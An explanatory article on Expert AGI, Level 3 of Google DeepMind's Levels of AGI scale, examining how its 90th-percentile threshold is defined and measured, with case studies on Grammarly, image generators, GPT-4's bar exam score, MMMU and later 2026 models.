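# Expert AGI: Level 3 of Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

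## What Level 3 requires

Expert AGI is a proposed grade for general-purpose artificial intelligence systems that perform at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Expert AGI is Level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 that eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed in November 2023. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) hoped the scale would give engineers and regulators common terms for partial progress towards AGI, as the levels of driving automation had for self-driving cars. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, published the paper in July 2024 as *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*.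 Morris and colleagues posted their latest revision on 24 September 2025.

"Levels of AGI" notes that 100 AI experts asked to define AGI would probably give 100 related but different answers. The paper reviews nine well-known definitions, including Alan Turing's imitation game and the charter of the AI company OpenAI, and draws from them six principles for a usable one. A definition should consider what a system can do, not how it does it, so an Expert AGI need not be conscious or think like a human. It should leave out physical tasks, so an Expert AGI needs no robot body. A system that shows the required ability in a laboratory qualifies even if nobody ever releases it. The test tasks should have ecological validity, meaning that they resemble real tasks people value. The last two principles, which led to the scale of levels, are to grade breadth as well as depth and to mark stages along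 the way instead of a single endpoint. The paper also adds a separate scale for how much of a task people hand over to AI, and links both scales to risks.

### Performance and generality

Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance threshold. A narrow system reaches the threshold on a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general system reaches it on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

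| Level | Performance threshold | General system at this level | Authors' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | General Non-AI | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Emerging AGI | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI | Not yet achieved |
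| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI | Not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Exceptional AGI | Not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Not yet achieved |

The thresholds are the same for narrow systems, for which "Levels of AGI" does give Level 3 examples, including the writing aid Grammarly and the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2.

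Let *T* be a list of tasks. For each task *t* in *T*, let *p(t)* be the system's percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. A general system is an Expert AGI if *p(t)* is at least 90 on at least a share *q* of the tasks. Morris and colleagues set the threshold of 90, but they don't specify *T* or *q*, and they give only one example of how to choose the skilled adults. These gaps cause most of the difficulty with Level 3.

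Level 3 also falls between the better-known meanings of AGI. "Levels of AGI" matches most existing definitions to Competent AGI (Level 2), including that of Shane Legg, a co-author who helped to popularize the term. It matches OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, to Level 4. It matches none of the nine definitions it reviews to Level 3. On this scale, someone who announces "AGI" in the usual sense is therefore announcing something well short of Level 3.

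### Percentiles among people who have the skill

At Levels 2 through 4, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. In the paper's example, a tester would rank a system's English writing only against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so people who cannot write English do not inflate its ranking.

Comparing a system with skilled adults instead of all adults raises the standard more when the skill is rare. If only 1 adult in 100 can do a task, the top tenth of that group is the top 0.1% of all adults, so Level 3 on that task means beating 99.9% of adults. The standard is much lower for English writing, because literate, fluent adults are a very large group, and the 90th percentile among them is a good writer who may never have written for a living. The label "Expert" therefore fits some tasks better than others. Testers also have to decide who counts as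 skilled. For reading a chest X-ray, the group could be all doctors or only radiologists, and the 90th percentile of radiologists is a much higher standard.

One can infer, though Morris and colleagues do not, that an Expert AGI would have to match strong practitioners in many fields at once, because each task has its own skilled group: good contract lawyers at contracts, good translators at translation, good programmers at debugging. No single person does that. If someone had ten unrelated skills, the chance of being in the top tenth for every one would be 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. Real abilities tend to go together, which improves the odds, but hardly anyone has ten professional skills to begin with, and a test of generality would need many more than ten tasks.

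In a later Google DeepMind paper, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) compare AI models with groups of people instead of individuals, because no single person is equally good at everything. In *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at the human median and reserve "ASI" for one that beats large groups of experts. They say that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. That description fits Expert AGI, although the 2023 scale keeps the word "superintelligence" for Level 5.

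### Most tasks, including learning new ones

A general system's level is the minimum performance it must hold over most cognitive tasks, and higher results on some tasks do not raise it. Morris, Altman and colleagues describe a level as a floor of general capability with spikes rising above it. As of September 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall.

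An average would hide a model's unevenness across tasks. One illustration of how to measure that unevenness compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tests. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 13.2 against a human mean of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5. That is 1.99 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the top 3% if scores follow a normal distribution. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, it scored 41% against a human mean of 64.2%, which put it in about the bottom 16%. The Expert threshold, the 90th percentile, is about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean in a normal distribution, so the model was well above it in mathematics but far below it on the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, rose to 0.47 standard deviations above the mean on the puzzles, near the 68th percentile. Two tests cannot rate a general system,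 and AIME contestants are school students rather than the skilled adults in the definition, but the example shows why a model can excel at mathematics and still not be close to Level 3.

The range of tasks must include metacognitive ones, which draw on abilities such as learning new skills, knowing one's limits or knowing when to ask a person for help. Morris and colleagues call such abilities "key prerequisites" for generality. This requirement rules out a system that has memorized many skills but cannot learn another. The size of the skilled comparison group also varies by task. Nearly every adult can learn new things, so the group for learning is presumably close to the whole adult population, while the group for tax law is tiny. The 90th percentile would therefore represent quite different standards on the two tasks.

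### What a test should contain

"Levels of AGI" describes the properties that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, should have, but it does not provide one. The Google DeepMind researchers thought building it was too complex for one team and wanted other organizations and disciplines involved.

An AGI benchmark should be broad, covering language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the learning of new skills. It could draw on existing AI benchmarks, and on human intelligence tests if they are first shown to measure something meaningful in a computer system. "Levels of AGI" also calls for open-ended and interactive tasks, which human judges might have to assess, because they resemble real work better than questions a computer can mark. Such tasks make percentiles less precise. Calculating a percentile requires ranking people and systems together,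 and that ranking becomes less certain when judges disagree about the quality of an essay or a business plan. The uncertainty matters most for systems near the 90th percentile, the threshold for Level 3.

Nobody can list everything a sufficiently general system might do, so Morris and colleagues call for a "living benchmark", a task list that keeps growing, with an agreed way to generate new tasks. A fixed list also has the problem that developers can train towards it. But if the list grows, a system that passed last year may not pass this year, so a claim of Expert AGI would need to specify the date and version of the test.

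*Levels of AGI* leans towards including dangerous abilities such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry in the test, because most of them also have good uses. Testers would run those tasks in a sandbox sealed off from the outside world. The paper acknowledges that a public test could help malicious people improve a system's dangerous abilities, and it leaves that problem to further research.

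The paper's principles are in tension on one point. Under them, a system can qualify for a level by showing an ability, without being deployed. But the tasks used to test it should measure deployed rather than idealized performance, because a clumsy interface can keep ordinary users from getting the best out of a model. The same system could then be Expert when used by a specialist who knows how to prompt it and Competent when used by anyone else. A tester would have to choose which level to report.

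Morris and colleagues leave it to be decided for each task whether people in the comparison group may use tools, including AI-powered ones. Their example is the self-driving car. Most drivers now have some driver-assistance technology, so comparing the car with a person driving without any would be a poor test of whether it is safe enough. If the lawyers in a comparison group may consult an AI system, the 90th-percentile performance required for Level 3 rises, and it keeps rising as their tools improve. The same problem arises with superintelligence, since in the extreme case people could match one at any task by building one first. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit their hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010, but the Levels of AGI framework doesn't specify a year.

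### What the definition leaves open

Morris and colleagues list the open questions: which tasks make up the test, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. The last question is a little surprising because they call metacognitive abilities prerequisites. If such tasks are not compulsory, a system could fail most of them and still qualify on its other results.

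"Levels of AGI" describes the share of tasks on which a system must meet a level's threshold in three ways that do not quite agree. It first requires the threshold on "most" tasks. It then says that systems passing "the majority" of the benchmark can count as having that level of generality for practical purposes. In a footnote, it expects the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on 70 of 100 tasks and the 60th on the other 30 would be an Expert AGI if "majority" is read literally, but only a Competent AGI by the footnote's standard. The footnote is the more considered statement, since it addresses this question directly, and a strict reading suits a scale meant to measure generality. But the paper's wording also gives some support to a Level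 3 claim based on the looser reading.

Showing that a system has not reached a given level is much easier than showing that it has. A critic only has to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. To be granted the level, the system must pass the benchmark, including any new tasks the testers add. The pass mark is below 100%, so a qualifying system may still fail some tasks, but only if those failures are so specialized or unusual that they hardly matter in practice. Without this condition the two rules would conflict, because a system that passes 95 tasks out of 100 has still failed five, which would be enough to deny it the level. Trouble with an obscure notation would be acceptable, but not trouble with reading a clock or keeping track of a conversation. This standard is particularly hard for AI models to meet because, as Morris, Altman and colleagues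 point out, the models can reach expert level on difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple.

Later work has tried to fill some of these gaps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for comparing systems with people across ten mental faculties, though its human sample is adults with at least an upper secondary education rather than adults skilled at each task.

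### The "not yet achieved" entry

*Levels of AGI* marks Expert AGI "not yet achieved", as it does every general level above Emerging. It calls its placement of example systems approximate and says that an unambiguous rating would need a standard benchmark, which nobody had built yet.

The entry is also old, so it is not an assessment of current systems. The September 2025 revision mainly changed the name of Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) had used the new name that April for the level of capability that its safety plan addresses. The revision kept the 99th-percentile threshold and the assessment of language models, which is still dated September 2023 and still discusses ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. The table does list Gemini, which Google announced in December 2023, so it was edited at least once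 after that, but the revision did not assess the models of 2025.

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both co-wrote the original scale, wrote that current models were superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" for AGI, by which they meant Level 2. A system too narrow for Level 2 is also too narrow for Level 3, even if its best results are far above the 90th percentile.

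## Systems said to reach the 90th percentile on one task

No general system has a Level 3 rating, but Morris and colleagues rated three narrow systems at that level: Grammarly, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen. They report no percentile for any of the three, although a narrow rating should be easier to check than a general one because it needs only one task and one group of people. The best-known percentile claim of the period came from OpenAI, which announced in March 2023 that its GPT-4 model had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test that US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers.

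### Grammarly and human editors

Morris and colleagues list "spelling & grammar checkers such as Grammarly" as Expert Narrow AI without giving a reason. Testing the rating would require giving Grammarly and a large group of people the same faulty texts, scoring them all the same way and checking whether Grammarly beat nine people in ten. Researchers have done parts of this test, but their results can't be combined into a full one.

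The usual score for grammar correction is F0.5. It combines precision (*P*), the share of a corrector's changes that match an expert's, with recall (*R*), the share of the expert's changes that the corrector also made:

F0.5 = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

The F0.5 formula favours precision because a wrong correction usually does more harm than a missed one. In *ChatGPT or Grammarly?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran Grammarly on 100 sentences from CoNLL-2014, a standard test made from essays by non-native English speakers at a Singapore university. Grammarly had a precision of 67.3% and a recall of 51.1%, which means it missed about half of the errors that experts had marked. Its F0.5 was 63.3, compared with 60.8 for GECToR, a leading research system, and 53.1 for ChatGPT. No people took the test, so the result ranks Grammarly only against other programs.

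Bryant and Ng (2015) measured human scores on the same essays in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?* They had ten native speakers of British English, many with a background in English teaching, proofreading or linguistics, correct all 50 essays. One made 5,560 changes and another made 2,391. On one sentence examined closely, no two made exactly the same corrections. None of the ten scored above 75 when the others' corrections served as the answer key.

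Grammarly's 63 and that 75 are not directly comparable because they were scored against different answer keys. The scoring program compares each sentence with every available expert correction and keeps the best match, so a key with more corrections raises everyone's score. *Reaching Human-level Performance in Automatic Grammatical Error Correction* (Ge, Wei and Zhou, 2018) reports that a Microsoft Research system scored 60.00 against the two original annotators' corrections and 75.72 against those of all ten annotators. Wu and colleagues used the benchmark's official corrections, not the full set of ten.

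Ge and colleagues also made a like-for-like comparison, in which their system scored 74.84 and people scored 72.58, and called the result human-level performance. The human score is an average over the ten correctors, so beating it puts a system somewhere near the middle of the group, roughly the threshold for Level 2. To reach Level 3, the system would have to beat nine of the ten, which can't be checked because Ge and colleagues published no individual scores.

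F0.5 can also rank editors in the wrong order. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) asked three native speakers to rank two sets of expert corrections alongside the output of 12 systems, none of which was Grammarly. In one set, the experts had rewritten sentences for fluency, and in the other they had changed as little as possible. The judges ranked the fluent rewrites first, the language model GPT-3.5 second and the minimal corrections fifth. The standard F0.5 score rated the human corrections and GPT-3.5 below systems that the judges liked less.

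Professional editors also disagree, mostly about what needs changing. For *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), three editors independently revised the same 64 academic papers. Their rate of agreement was only about 0.3 on where to edit, but about 0.8 on the type of edit when they had picked the same passage. A percentile requires ranking editors by skill, which is hard when they disagree about what needs editing.

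The most direct comparison is a small study, *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* (August, Gray and colleagues, 2026). It compared the free version of Grammarly with a professional copyeditor and a university-hosted version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan researchers.

| | Grammarly | Copyeditor | GPT-4o tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar corrections | 4 | 5 | 1 |
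| Punctuation, spacing and capitals | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Unclear passages flagged | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Changes for readability | 5 | 21 | 83 |
| Readability changes judged to be improvements | 2 | 19 | 51 |

Grammarly came close to the copyeditor on grammar but fell far short of her on the rest of the job. The evidence is thin because there was only one editor, she saw whole papers while the software received single paragraphs, and the judges belonged to the team that ran her training program. The GPT-4o tool had the opposite fault to Grammarly's, making many changes that didn't help. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) still describes such over-correction as a common problem with language models.

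These studies neither support nor refute a 90th-percentile rating for Grammarly, because nearly all of them use experts as the human standard. The paper's comparison group for English writing is literate, fluent adults. Grammarly may well catch more spelling and grammar mistakes than 90% of them, but none of these studies tested that. At copyediting, compared with professional copyeditors, the little evidence available suggests Grammarly is well below Level 3.

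### Image generators and artists

Morris and colleagues say DALL-E 2 qualifies because it makes images "of higher quality than most people are able to draw". They give no reason for including Imagen.

The paper's comparison with "most people" doesn't match its definition of Expert, which requires performance in the top tenth of people who can illustrate. "Most people" could mean any share above half, and it includes everyone who never learned to draw. Suppose 5 adults in 100 can illustrate well. A generator that beat the other 95 and lost to all five would be at the 95th percentile of adults but at the bottom of the skilled group. The paper doesn't compare generators with that group.

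Morris and colleagues kept DALL-E 2 out of Level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced nonsensical or illegible text. Those errors also cast doubt on a Level 3 rating, since an illustrator in the top tenth of the profession rarely draws the wrong number of fingers by accident.

Later studies that did include artists mostly favour them. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), people rated images for originality, vividness, aesthetic appeal and two other qualities, which the researchers combined into one creativity score. Visual artists scored highest. Non-artists came next, about level with a generator given human ideas, and the generator scored lowest without them. On this evidence, a generator with human help does about as well as untrained people, which is weaker than even the DALL-E 2 rationale assumes.

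*Probing and Inducing Combinational Creativity in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar ranking. Fifty participants ranked images by artists and by five generators for novelty and for how well they conveyed a theme, and they ranked the artists' images higher overall. Their preference for the artists was more consistent when the generator was weaker.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) found no significant difference between average ratings of AI and human paintings, but it used only two of each. Viewers clearly preferred the AI painting in one pair and the human painting in the other, so the overall result reflects the researchers' choice of paintings more than the abilities of artists in general.

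By November 2026, image generators were being compared with top designers. *DesignTaste* (2026) gave six current generators the same briefs as award-winning designs and scored the results. On 100 poster briefs, a model called ArtArk beat the award-winning work 57 times, tied 8 times and lost 35 times. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst came second, with 23 wins, 11 ties and 66 losses. On a second set of 303 briefs, Sunburst won 122 times and lost 163 times. Its average score was just below 80 and the award-winning designs' average was just above 80, a difference of less than one point.

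Prizewinners are much harder to beat than skilled illustrators in general. A generator that equals or beats one of them on a third of poster briefs could be well inside the top tenth of working designers. That would make Level 3 a reasonable guess for the best image generators of 2026, whether or not DALL-E 2 deserved that rating. It is still a guess because an AI model, gpt-6.1-sol, prepared the briefs and judged the posters, and people might rank them differently. The comparison also didn't include a sample of ordinary professional designers, so it doesn't show where the 90th percentile lies.

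### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Unlike the other cases, the bar exam has a real distribution of human scores. Many US states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which has a maximum of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical writing tasks based on a file of documents. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated exam on which GPT-4 scored 297 and ChatGPT scored 213. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273. OpenAI reported GPT-4's score as 298 and described it as around the top 10% of test takers.

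The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. Katz and colleagues converted GPT-4's score in a footnote to their March 2023 draft, using a chart from a recent exam, which turned out to be the one Illinois held in February 2019. On that chart, 300 points is the 90th percentile.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted the score of 298 for the sake of argument and changed only the group of test-takers it was compared with.

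| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part | Points needed for the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | near 90th | 95th | 69th | 300 |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th | 320 |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | just over 330 |
| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th | 340 |

GPT-4's percentile falls because each comparison group is stronger than the one before. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in 2021, 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers sat the February exam, and in 2023 only 43% of February candidates passed, compared with 68% in July. GPT-4 scores at about the 90th percentile among February candidates and the 68th among July candidates. Around 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeating the exam, so excluding them lowers its percentile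 further.

Martínez had no published score distribution for first-time takers, so he assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6 points and estimated its width from pass rates in New York. GPT-4's 298 points beat 62% of that group. About 31% of the group scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Excluding them, GPT-4 beat (62 − 31) / 69, or 45%, of the remaining test-takers. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for these remaining test-takers, but the detailed results give the 45th, which matches the arithmetic.

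On the Levels of AGI scale, the same score of 298 is on the edge of Level 3 when compared with February candidates, at Level 2 when compared with July candidates or first-time test takers, and just short of Level 2 when compared with people who passed.

Bar exam candidates who passed are the best match for "skilled adults", because the definition excludes people who lack the skill and the exam is meant to identify those people. One could argue for first-time takers instead, because a law graduate who narrowly fails still knows a good deal of law. February candidates are hard to defend as the comparison group, since most are retaking the exam after failing it. GPT-4 scores well below the 90th percentile among both those who passed and first-time takers.

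In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism and stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. The second argument doesn't favor the 90th percentile over the 68th, because the July chart that gives the 68th dates from 2018, also before the pandemic. Neither argument, as Reuters reports them, answers the objection that February candidates are unusually weak. Both sides agreed that the lack of published score distributions makes any conversion to a percentile uncertain.

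The essay scores are uncertain as well. A law professor and a practising attorney, who both co-wrote the study, graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with sample good answers. They had no official marking guide and at first knew whose work they were reading. They say they marked conservatively and that outside lawyers who saw selected answers gave equal or higher marks. Martínez calculates that a written score 9 points lower would put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile of licensed attorneys on that half of the exam. GPT-4 would still have passed the exam overall, which was the study's main claim.

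The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, which dates from early 2023, and the choice of comparison group matters less as scores rise. By Martínez's estimates, a model that scored 340 or more would be at or above the 90th percentile in all four comparison groups. That would make it Expert at the bar exam, but not necessarily at law. Martínez points out that the exam covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, that lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions, and that candidates have little reason to aim much above the pass mark.

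### Potential and realistic use

A percentile also depends on who operates the system. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but say it may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write prompts that produce its best results. They cite user studies and PromptBase, a marketplace for effective prompts, as evidence. Skill with images seems to help as well. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) tested 50 professional artists and 49 comparable laypeople on the same tasks with the same image generator, and concluded that expertise improves how people use AI.

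Prompting can make a large difference to GPT-4's bar exam score. Martínez gave it the multiple-choice questions in two ways. It got 70.9% right when told only to answer the question, and 79.5% with fuller instructions and several worked examples. That raised it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who passed the exam, and from the 70th to the 95th among July candidates. Measured against July candidates, the user's prompt can therefore move GPT-4 from Competent to Expert on this half of the exam.

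The paper's principles don't settle which of the two results should count. The higher one shows what a determined user could get from the system, and the lower one shows what a typical customer will get.

Using more prompts does not always make a large difference. August and colleagues used a single prompt for their copyediting test because they thought busy researchers wouldn't manage more than one. When they tried a series of smaller prompts on one paragraph, the edits were much the same.

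## Measuring the threshold for a general system

Rating a general system requires a percentile on each of a long list of tasks. Even on the bar exam, which thousands of people take every year, a single GPT-4 score was given four different percentiles, and few other tasks have as many human scores to compare against. Two research groups have worked on this problem directly. One built a benchmark of college exam questions in 2023 with Level 3 as its stated target, and the other, at Google DeepMind, published a testing protocol in March 2026.

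### MMMU, a benchmark "for Expert AGI"

Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *MMMU* that college exams were a natural starting point because colleges write them to assess adults who have specialized in a subject. Their benchmark has 11,550 questions in 30 subjects, including accounting, music, clinical medicine and electronics. Nearly all the questions combine text with an image, such as a chart, a chemical structure or a medical scan, and 94% are multiple choice. The researchers left out law and linguistics because they couldn't find enough questions with images, so a perfect score would still leave some important fields untested.

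GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, scored 55.7%, compared with about 24% for random guessing. For a human baseline, 90 final-year college students, three per subject, each answered 30 questions in their own subject and could consult their textbooks. Yue and colleagues report scores of 76.2% for the worst, 82.6% for the medium and 88.6% for the best. Each student answered questions in only one subject, so each figure must combine 30 people, apparently the lowest, middle or highest scorer in each subject. The worst and best scores differ by less than four questions out of 30.

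Yue and colleagues think an Expert AGI must score well on MMMU, but they caution that a strong score is not sufficient. College exams are not the only tasks that matter, and an MMMU score does not map directly onto the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

Even the "best" human score is a poor estimate of the threshold. A randomly chosen expert has a 90% chance of being below the 90th percentile, so the chance that all three experts are below it is 0.9³, or 73%. The best of three therefore exceeds the 90th percentile only 27% of the time, and is at the 75th percentile on average. A model that only equalled the 88.6% would most likely be at Level 2. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the top tenth, the researchers would have needed 29 students in each subject, or 870 in all.

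Final-year students may also be the wrong skilled adults to compare a system with. A practising doctor knows more medicine than an undergraduate but has answered exam questions less recently.

### MMMU-Pro and its human estimate

Models improved quickly on MMMU, partly by exploiting shortcuts. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *MMMU-Pro* that models could answer some questions without the image. They removed questions that text-only models could usually get right, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and added a version that showed the whole question in a screenshot or photo. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the original test, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the screenshot and photo version.

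That difficulty lasted about two years. By 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 90.64% on Vals AI's public leaderboard, *MMMU Pro* (2026), and the top 20 models were within about four points of one another. Vals AI now considers the test saturated and no longer runs it on new models. It compares the scores with the human range from the original MMMU and concludes that the leading models have slightly surpassed the upper bound of expert performance.

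To save time and money, Yue and colleagues estimated human performance on MMMU-Pro by re-scoring the original students' answers to 577 questions that the new test kept, instead of having people take it. They treated answers without working as guesses and credited only a small share of them. They assumed people would do equally well with screenshots, and acknowledge that their method could bias the results.

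| Score (%) | Original MMMU | MMMU-Pro, four options | MMMU-Pro, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest students | 76.2 | 75.4 | 73.0 |
| Middle students | 82.6 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
| Highest students | 88.6 | 88.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 90.64 | |

Vals AI used the four-option format, where the highest estimate happens to match the original 88.6%, so Fable 5.1 is two points above it. But 88.6% is an average over subjects, not an upper bound on what people can score. Even with ten options, the estimates for the highest-scoring students in physics and marketing are 100%.

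The estimates allow a rough guess at the 90th percentile. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of three people's scores are on average 1.69 standard deviations apart. The four-option estimates are 13.2 points apart, which implies a standard deviation of about 7.8 points around a mean of 82%. The 90th percentile would then be about 92%, and Fable 5.1 would be near the 87th percentile, just short of Level 3.

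Chance could easily reverse that result. Each student answered only about 19 of the 577 questions, so one lucky guess raises a student's score by about five points. Fable 5.1 answered about 1,700 questions, so chance affects its score much less. Some of the spread among students must be due to chance. If that part has a standard deviation of 5 points, real differences in ability have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the 90th percentile drops to just under 90%, which is below Fable 5.1's score. The best models of 2026 are close to the Expert threshold for college exam questions, but the human baseline is too small to show whether they are above or below it.

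### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, propose testing the abilities behind many tasks instead of sampling subjects. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

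The protocol has three steps:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Developers should not see the tasks in advance, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give a large sample of people the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its "cognitive profile".

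The definition of Level 3 leaves the task list *T* and the share *q* unspecified. The ten faculties stand in for *T*, and the strongest example profiles set *q* at 100% by requiring a given percentile on all ten. However, Burnell and colleagues don't assign levels, and none of their examples uses the 90th percentile. The examples are a system below the human median on at least one faculty, one above the median on all ten, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten.

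A larger difference lies in the human sample, which is meant to represent educated adults in general, not people skilled at each task. To convert between the two groups, let *s* be the share of adults who have the skill, and assume that every skilled adult outperforms every unskilled one. The *L*th percentile of skilled adults is then this percentile of all adults:

100 − *s* × (100 − *L*)

| Share of adults with the skill | Percentile of all adults needed for Level 2 | Percentile of all adults needed for Level 3 |
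|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50th | 90th |
| 50% | 75th | 95th |
| 20% | 90th | 98th |
| 10% | 95th | 99th |
| 1% | 99.5th | 99.9th |

If one adult in five has a skill, a system at the 90th percentile of all adults only equals the median skilled adult. That makes it Competent, while Level 3 begins at the 98th percentile of all adults. The same arithmetic applies to the protocol's somewhat better-educated sample. The difference between all adults and skilled adults matters little for attention or memory, where nearly everyone counts as skilled because everyone uses them daily. It matters much more for problem solving, which Burnell and colleagues define as solving problems specific to a field.

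Sampling error adds to the difficulty. Suppose a system outperforms 90 of 100 people on one faculty. The 95% confidence interval for its true percentile runs from roughly the 83rd to the 95th, so the system could be well short of Level 3 or comfortably past it. It would have to outperform 96 of the 100 people for the lower end of the interval to exceed the 90th percentile. With a sample of 1,000 people, outperforming 900 narrows the interval to about the 88th to the 92nd percentile.

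Requiring a pass on all ten faculties compounds the error. Suppose 100 people are tested on each faculty and the errors are independent. A system exactly at the 90th percentile on every faculty would outperform at least 90 people on each of the ten less than once in 200 attempts. A system at the 95th percentile would do so about nine times in ten. If the same people take all the tests, the errors won't be fully independent, but a tester would still have to decide in advance how much error to allow for.

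Burnell and colleagues name other sources of uncertainty that a larger sample won't remove. A task may not isolate the ability it is supposed to measure, and an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task. Burnell's team also judged in March 2026 that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lacked good tests, and said it was working with academic researchers to build some.

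ARC-AGI-3 tests learning with game-like environments whose rules a player has to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Burnell and colleagues favor testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, so the higher score is arguably the relevant one.

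ARC-AGI-3 also has a human baseline. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Since almost any adult can learn a new game, this is good evidence of Level 2 performance at this kind of learning. But a comparison with the median doesn't show whether Astra would beat nine people in ten.

### Whether any current system is an Expert AGI

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the best AI systems are past the Expert threshold in some fields, above all mathematics, but fall short of it on much ordinary professional work, so none of them qualifies as an Expert AGI.

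After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society, which compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence, points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. If they meant AGI in the usual Level 2 sense, both statements could be true even if no system has reached Level 3.

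The case for Astra is strongest in mathematics. It solved 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. That score isn't a percentile, but it leaves so little room for anyone to do better that Astra is almost certainly above the 90th percentile of mathematicians on problems of this kind. The same reasoning doesn't work for Astra's lower scores, such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without scores from skilled people on the same tasks, we can't tell whether either result meets the Expert threshold.

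A very high score in one field is also weak evidence of performance on "most tasks". Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on a combined index of mathematics tests but trailed Fable 5.1 on the equivalent index for software engineering. A system also should not be credited with another system's work. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only formalized and checked it.

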